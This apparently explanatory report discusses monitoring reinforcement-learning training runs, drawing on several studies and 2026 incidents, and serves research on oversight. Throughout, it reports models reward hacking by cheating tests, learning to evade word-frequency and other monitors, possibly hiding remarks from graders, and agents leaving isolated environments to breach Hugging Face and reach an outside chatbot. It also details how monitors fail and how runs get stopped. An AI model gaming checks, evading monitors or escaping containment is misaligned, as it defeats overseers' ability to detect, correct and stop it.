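The inequality given earlier fits this pattern. If honest attempts pass about 30% of the time and the monitor makes no mistakes, λ has to exceed 0.7. A weight of 0.5 is too small, because a flagged cheating solution still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns nothing. A weight of 1 is only just large enough, so it works slowly, but it eventually brought cheating to zero in six runs of up to 360 steps.

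A separate language model judged the solutions, so the penalty did not simply teach the model to avoid this monitor's flag. However, the instructions told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and one version said that recognising the test inputs was acceptable. Cheating that a prompt invites may be easier to remove with a penalty than cheating that a model has discovered during training. "Honest" solutions were also not necessarily correct. Only 16% to 17% of attempts under strong penalties also passed a set of hidden tests, though that was far above the 3% to 6% without a penalty.

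The same team also tried a monitor based on word frequencies, but the model learned to evade it. At first this monitor gave a cheating solution a higher score than an honest one 96% of the time. By step 240 it did so only 14% of the time, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. The activation monitor, which had not been used during that run, flagged 96% of the cheating solutions.

A team without a second monitor might not know whether its model still cheats. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained six models against monitors that estimate how early a model settles on its answer, since cheating models tended to settle early. By the end of training, the median monitor score was zero in all six runs, but three of the models cheated on 9% to 16% of attempts and the other three on 88% to 94%. The runs used two monitor designs,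 and runs with the same design differed only in their random seeds.

Zhou and Tao also found a simpler failure. A probe passed its test when it read activations at the end of the program, but during training the software read them at a later position. The score was almost zero from the first step, so the penalty had practically no effect, and by the end of all three runs, the model was cheating on more than 95% of attempts. A team that saw only the score could have concluded that the model was not cheating.

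### Reasoning that entered the reward by accident

A team can also train on a monitor's evidence without meaning to. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models grading episodes for several of its releases could read the chain of thought. The company found the error after building a system to detect such exposure automatically. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

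OpenAI investigated and concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. The graders gave similar rewards with and without the reasoning, and a general measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the error and found no difference in that measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The reviewer, from an organisation that works on AI safety, writes that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the error had raised about releasing the models. The rest of the concern is about effects too small for these measurements. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of episodes merely because their prompts differ, so a comparison could easily miss a 1% effect of seeing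 it. If training used ten trillion tokens, the review's guess, then

1% × 1.5% × 10¹³ = 1.5 billion tokens

would still carry the effect. This may be more training than most experiments on the subject have used in total.

In the review's hypothetical example, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those episodes. That would be 15 episodes in a million (the review's own figure is ten times too high). Over a large run, the model might learn to leave out such remarks without changing its reasoning on ordinary tasks, which is what the general measure tests. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at about 3%. Even then, developers could probably still see an attempt at a harmful action in the reasoning, but they would have lost early evidence about the model's aims.

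OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately applied training pressure to the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, yet the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined changed little. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties but notes that training might affect rare remarks differently.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward during Claude Mythos's training, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes. A rule against training on a monitor's evidence therefore depends on software that reliably checks which data each grader can read.

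### Whether to train on monitors at all

The case for keeping monitors out of the reward is that a team needs at least one test that training has not shaped. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a discussion in which Bronson Schoen argues that a team that trains on a model's behaviour can still inspect its reasoning, and a team that trains on the reasoning can still inspect the activations. If a team trains on the activations and the bad behaviour vanishes, it has nothing deeper left to inspect. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any method that seems to solve reward hacking unless somebody has shown that it hides the problem, though he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

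Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replies that if training makes one kind of probe unreliable, another kind may still work, and so may a probe for a different concept. He also points out that all alignment training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, such as a human rating, so the useful question is which stand-ins to use. He worries more about retraining a probe every hundred steps during a run than about using a fixed one. Each retraining would block more of the ways a model could evade the probe, until possibly no probe could read its activations.

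The experiments suggest that a monitor kept out of training is a useful test only if it differs enough from the monitor used in training. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the runs they examined. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges read the same text and probably shared some weaknesses. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the monitor kept out of training did much better. It read activations, whereas the monitor used to penalise the model counted words. A team that wants to keep a reliable test should therefore reserve a monitor that uses a different kind of evidence from the one in training.

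Penalties can also produce real honesty. The essay describes work by the research organisation FAR, in which a lie detector helped decide which answers training rewarded, although human raters preferred lies that went undetected. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Penalising changes to the model's outputs, to keep it close to an honest starting point, had a similar effect.

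The strongest reply is that a team can measure the catch rate only where it already knows which answers are lies. In a real run, the team would have to assume that a rate measured beforehand still holds, but Wong and colleagues' judges lost much of their accuracy during training. Checking a sample of episodes by hand throughout the run would reduce this problem, provided the people checking can recognise the behaviour.

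Some monitor signals are also riskier to train on than others. In another study the essay discusses, Kaufmann and colleagues found that training made reasoning less informative when the reward for reasoning conflicted with the reward for results. They expect no such harm when the two rewards are unrelated or aligned. Penalising a model for mentioning a hack that still earns reward creates a conflict, while rewarding clear language usually doesn't. By this reasoning, a team should fix a known flaw in the tests before it considers any penalty, because the model then no longer has an easier way to earn the reward than solving the task honestly.

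A model's reasoning can become less informative even when it is left out of the reward. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* explains that grading only the final answer can also change the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which the model learned to hack. Its reasoning matched its actions in one run but not in the other, which had a penalty for moving away from the original model. This looks like the reverse of FAR's result with a similar penalty, but two runs are too few to establish a conflict.

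Teams may be able to avoid part of the dispute by reducing reward hacking without a monitor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in how the model processes the prompt but lets its answers change. On three tasks where ordinary training produced hacking rates of up to 100%, this kept them under 3%, with the same or better accuracy. Because the reward would include no monitor's verdict, a monitor could still serve as an independent test.

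### What a learner makes of interruptions

A monitor can also affect learning by interrupting an episode, even if nobody intends the interruption as a punishment. In their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked when such interruptions would leave learning unaffected. They call a learner safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without any interruptions.

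Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside to carry boxes in. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it back. Suppose sorting earns 6 points and carrying in a box earns 10, but rain cuts short half of the trips, which then earn nothing. The designers want the robot to go outside whenever nobody stops it. But its trips earn only 5 points on average, so it may learn to stay inside, where nobody interrupts it.

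The effect of the monitor's verdict on learning depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target, which is the immediate reward r plus γ times the estimated value of the next situation s′. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

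Q-learning: r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning uses the best action b available in the next situation, whether or not the robot took it, while Sarsa uses a′, the action that came next. With γ = 1, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 10, because carrying a box is the best action there, even on days when somebody forced the robot back. Sarsa averages the forced returns with the completed trips and gets 5.

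Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that unmodified Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by replacing a′, the next action in the learning target, with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as though nobody had interfered. The proof for Q-learning requires that interruptions leave the robot enough chances to keep trying every action. It also assumes that an interruption changes only what the robot does. If someone subtracts points for each interruption, Q-learning will learn to avoid interruptions.

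Methods such as GRPO resemble Sarsa in this respect, because they reinforce what happened in each episode. If a monitor stops a suspicious episode and the software gives it a reward of zero, the stop acts as a penalty. Discarding the interrupted episodes would solve the robot's problem, because rain doesn't depend on the robot's behaviour, and the remaining trips outside would correctly average 10 points. But a monitor's interruptions do depend on the model's behaviour, so the remaining episodes are the ones it did not flag, and training on them again favours evasion. Pausing the whole run between updates has neither effect, because the pause is not part of any episode and changes no reward.

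## Stopping a run and the role of human approval

Pausing a whole run between updates changes neither the weights nor the reward, so it distorts learning less than the other strong actions a monitor could take. But it leaves expensive processors idle, and someone has to decide when training may continue. In 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed rules on who makes these decisions, and revised them several times within months.

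### From an alert to a pause

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had misbehaviour monitors, but according to Diario TI's news report *OpenAI*, they were not running on those evaluations.

In August, the company extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the steps:

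1. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass on anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators, which use more computation, examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
3. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

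Under the fourth rule, an engineer who is still unsure after 30 minutes should pause. The company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags the activity, so dangerous activity could continue for an hour without anyone missing a deadline.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's output adds roughly 20% to the inference compute used to generate it. If a reinforcement-learning run spends 70% of its compute on generating attempts, monitoring all of them adds 14% to the total, or $280 an hour in the example run that costs $2,000 an hour. Watching the loss costs almost nothing by comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

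NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the four layers the system had by October. The classifiers in the first layer are designed to miss few violations, even if that means more false alarms. A language model in the second layer also reviews a random 5% of the activity the classifiers don't flag. If the classifiers missed 100 violations, about five would reach the language model this way, which might be enough to expose a weakness. However, a single missed violation would still have a 95% chance of not being reviewed.

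The language model reviews OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement-learning runs directly, without the classifiers. A third layer investigates what the language model flags, and for sensitive work a fourth compares the transcripts with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation. When paging is on, a high-priority alert typically reaches staff within 15 minutes. OpenAI keeps flagged episodes in training with their rewards unchanged, to avoid teaching the model being trained to hide from the monitor.

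OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July through this system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the real breach of Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the system after studying that incident, so the replay doesn't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar one.

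### A fast alert and a slow stop

A real incident tested the August rules on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes (CIOL reports about 12), and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, until someone stopped it manually.

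Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains the delay. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, there was confusion over whether it should stop at all. Even a perfect detector would have ended the run only about 15 minutes sooner.

The wording of the August rule may have allowed this confusion. The Next Web reported that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in time, whereas OpenAI's post says only that staff are expected to pause it. If everyone hesitates, the run stops under The Next Web's version but continues under OpenAI's.

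OpenAI's later investigation also found that the monitoring system had rated some related cases as less serious than the company expected, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. In some alerts, the system took an agent's failure to find what it wanted as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside service, although it had. A rule that pauses a run only for the most serious alerts would have let such cases continue.

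OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Its September guidelines, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend a priority alert that notifies someone on call and automatically pauses the affected run. By late October, some critical alerts could do this, and the company was working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

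### Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that decides whether each research job may keep using a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. A new job registers with the service and receives an identifier. If the job involves agents, OpenAI requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. Each time the job requests output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room before responding.

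A person or a monitor can order the service to stop a job. Every engine then refuses that job's requests, whichever model they are for. The job's own code keeps running, as ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) points out, but it receives no more model output. A program an agent has already started might therefore continue until somebody ends it.

The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because permissions are cached so that the service doesn't have to handle every request afresh. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect the problem or decide to stop, which accounted for nearly all of the delay in September. Control Room would have made a large difference in September only if the monitor had given the order itself, or if staff had known at once that they should give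 it.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers often write and change the code of individual jobs, which may contain errors. Nearly all research jobs use one of a few versions of the inference software, so a check there still works when an experiment's code is broken. The company also searches continuously for engines started without the check.

Control Room is fail-closed, meaning that the engines refuse all requests while the service is unavailable. If 100,000 processors at $2 an hour depended on it, an outage rate of 0.1%, or about nine hours a year, would cost about $1.8 million a year in idle time. But if the engines allowed requests during an outage, an attacker or a badly behaved agent could escape control by disabling the service. Rao and Advani's supervisor lets training continue when its output is invalid, which is reasonable for a learning rate but would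 be dangerous for containment.

OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to judge how well these rules work. CIOL found no figures on how often anyone has used Control Room to end a job, or on how many of those stops followed a false alarm. The October post on monitoring gave no detection rates either, according to Diario TI. False alarms are evidently common enough to limit what the monitor may do, since OpenAI acknowledged in the post that they prevent it from paging staff around the clock for every kind of work. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can page someone at night. Other alerts page people during working hours, and paging is off for internal use of Codex.

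### Decisions above a single run

Larger decisions, such as whether to scale up training or release a model, go through slower reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, so the group can't block a decision by itself. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

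Anthropic reached a different conclusion in August. Citing a 186-page risk report, it argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Later in the year, it delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. Both positions concern whether the company should train and do not address who may stop a run already under way.

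The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties review to how a company uses a model. It calls for a safety case before external release once a model reaches certain capability levels. For capabilities that could speed up AI research, it also calls for one before large internal deployments. Such a review can take weeks, so it suits a release but is too slow to stop an agent that is already misbehaving.

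Late in 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability limits. They suggested setting these limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and can be calculated from the loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A training monitor could easily enforce a lower limit on perplexity by halting a run when the loss falls too low. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives about 6.7. However, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could become more dangerous without crossing the limit.

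### What people can contribute

A person may know things that the telemetry doesn't record. Meta's 2022 paper on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, gives an early example. Engineers trained the model on 992 processors for about two months. They restarted it by hand after hardware failures, and when the loss repeatedly diverged, they lowered the learning rate and returned to an earlier checkpoint.

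The engineers noticed that the divergence usually coincided with a collapse in the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. From then on, they restarted from checkpoints where the loss scale was still healthy. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Software can apply a pattern like this once engineers have found it, so the case most clearly shows the value of people in handling failures that nobody yet understands.

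Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a failure whose handling would have been harder to automate. The company planned to train SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens. After about 1 trillion, the loss looked normal, but the model was scoring worse than the team expected from a smaller predecessor. The team listed what had changed since the predecessor, then trained small models to test one of the changes, the method of splitting weight matrices across processors. An error had given the pieces on different processors the same random seed, so they did not start from independent values. The team fixed the error and restarted training from the beginning.

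A monitor that looked for loss spikes would have found nothing, and a rollback could not have helped because every checkpoint came from the faulty start. A monitor with access to the predecessor's scores might have detected the gap, perhaps earlier than the team did. But finding the cause required an experiment outside the run, and the repair meant giving up about 9% of the planned training.

People can also question whether a measurement still represents what they want. For example, an engineer who has just fixed tests that the model was exploiting knows that the resulting drop in reward is a good sign. A monitor could not work this out from reward data alone, however much it had.

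Some decisions also need a person who is accountable for them. After the September case, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. That meant giving up work that may have been sound in order to reduce a risk that was hard to estimate. A monitor could recommend such a decision, but it couldn't explain it to an outside organisation that had been harmed, or bear the consequences of being wrong. Making someone responsible is fair only if they have enough time and evidence to reach a different conclusion from the monitor's.

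### Why people make unreliable supervisors

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with this division of work. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Manual skills also fade without use, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when skill matters most.

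More reliable training runs could make this worse. The largest K2-Horizon model needed 40 rollbacks of more than 250 steps, as well as shorter restarts, which is enough to keep engineers in practice. The 3.7-billion-weight model needed one such rollback in 1.1 million steps, or about 127 days at 10 seconds per step. An engineer working only on that run would have had almost no practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

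A person who reviews an alert may simply agree with the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

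Budzyń and colleagues (2025) also found newer evidence that skills fade, in a study of doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

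Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI. Most of these tasks have little in common with supervising a training run, but the pattern suggests that a person is more useful for diagnosing a fault like SmolLM3's than for checking whether a loss has passed a threshold.

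Alert fatigue adds to the problem. If only 5% of alerts are correct, an engineer who dismisses every alert unread will be right 95% of the time and will finish much sooner than a careful colleague. Until a real failure gets through, ordinary performance records might even make the careless engineer look better.

### Before, during or after

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is useful for comparing forms of approval. It separates four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It also ranks ten levels of automation. At the fifth level, the computer acts if a person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before acting. At the seventh, it acts first and then informs the person.

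The table shows how these three levels apply to pausing a run, assuming that a reviewer reaches the right verdict 15 minutes after a daytime alert but doesn't see a night-time alert for eight hours.

| Form of approval | After a true alarm, the run continues for | After a false alarm, the run stops for |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the pause | 15 minutes by day, 8 hours by night | No time |
| Pause unless vetoed within 30 minutes | 15 minutes by day, 30 minutes by night | No time by day, 7.5 hours by night |
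| Immediate pause, review afterwards | Under a minute | 15 minutes by day, 8 hours by night |

At $2,000 an hour, a false alarm under the last rule costs $500 by day and $16,000 by night. Ten of each in a month would cost $165,000, or $10,000 if a reviewer were available around the clock. Much of the cost of automatic pauses comes from waiting for a person, so employing more reviewers may save more than improving the monitor.

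In practice, OpenAI's August rule required human approval to stop a run. Staff had 30 minutes to clear an alert, which resembles a veto, but the run stopped only when somebody acted. The safeguard OpenAI described in October would give staff a real veto over stopping the run. When a critical alert pauses a run automatically, people review the decision afterwards. OpenAI had already used that arrangement on a smaller scale in July, when a monitor could pause a user's session with an agent and the user could let it continue if the alarm was false.

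Which rule is best depends on how quickly harm accumulates. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, k the cost of each minute of needless pause, and H the harm done in each minute that a real failure continues. Pausing at once costs (1 − p)k on average for each minute of waiting, while leaving the run alone until someone approves costs pH. An immediate pause is therefore better when

H / k > (1 − p) / p

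The reviewer's response time doesn't affect whether an immediate pause is worthwhile, because the harm from continuing and the time wasted by pausing both grow in proportion to it. If 5% of alarms are right, a minute of a real failure has to do more than 19 times as much harm as a minute of unnecessary pause. A diverging loss does far less harm than that, since letting the run continue mostly wastes the same processor time that a pause would. In that case, an immediate pause is worthwhile only if more than half of the alarms are right. An agent that may be attacking another organisation's systems could easily do enough harm to justify an immediate pause, even when most alarms are false.

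Human approval in advance is better suited to changes in what the model learns, such as a new reward proposed by the monitor. A wrong approval can affect every later update, while an hour's delay does little harm unless the current reward is already causing serious problems. A veto is weaker because the change goes ahead if no reviewer responds, and review afterwards may come when thousands of updates already depend on the new reward.

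### Letting a monitor pause but not resume

One proposal lets a monitor pause a run on its own but requires a person to approve resuming it, changing the reward or editing the weights. This makes sense because a needless pause does limited damage. The weights stay the same, and a reviewer who finds that the alarm was false can resume the run from where it stopped. But a mistaken change to the reward or weights can affect everything the model learns afterward.

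The monitor must still raise few false alarms. Suppose each needless pause lasts 25 minutes, with 15 for review and 10 for relaunching the run. If 1% of steps set off a false alarm, there would be one after every 17 minutes of training, and the run would be idle 60% of the time. At 0.1% the idle share would be 13%, and at 0.01% it would be 1.5%. A team could accept being idle 1.5% of the time for a run with serious risks, but 60% would make training almost impossible and put pressure on the team to switch off the monitor.

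However, a person should not have to approve every restart. Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most caused by hardware. If each restart had waited 15 minutes for approval, the run would have lost about 105 hours, or 8% of its time. At $2 an hour for each of its 16,384 processors, that would have cost about $3.4 million. The reviewer would also soon have been approving restarts by habit. Hardware recovery has a clear test of success, so software can resume the run if that test passes.

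Routine restarts after loss spikes can also go ahead automatically, up to a set number of failed attempts, after which an engineer has to approve the next one. When the K2 Team's largest run kept restarting from the same checkpoint, the team relied on somebody to notice. At 25 minutes per attempt, a rule that required approval after three failures would have alerted an engineer after 75 minutes.

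For behavioural alarms, the case for human approval is much stronger, because restoring a checkpoint doesn't show that the cause has gone. But a reviewer who resumes the run after every alarm without repairing anything lets training continue towards the same behaviour, and one who keeps restarting it until no alarm sounds is using the monitor to select a model, just as an automatic system would. The reviewer should therefore record what caused the alarm, what changed, and which test would show that the change had worked.

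A team could reduce the idle time from needless pauses by stopping only the flagged episode and letting the rest of the run continue. But the interruption affects what the model learns, whether the team scores the stopped episode as a failure or discards it. Suspending the whole run avoids this problem but causes more idle time. Cutting off one job's output, as Control Room can, also works as a suspension if the job's code waits and doesn't score the unfinished episodes as failures.

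The rule also needs to cover what happens when nobody answers. After an uncertain loss alarm, resuming automatically after an hour may be sensible, since continuing mostly risks wasted compute. After a containment alarm, the run should stay paused however long the reviewer takes, because with a timer the monitor could only delay the run.

A team can measure whether its reviewers are checking alerts carefully by planting test alerts with known answers. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If a reviewer correctly handles 17 of 20 planted alerts, the estimated success rate is 85%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The tests also give reviewers practice with failures that have become rare. They can include cases where the monitor's recommendation is wrong, which the radiologists found hardest.
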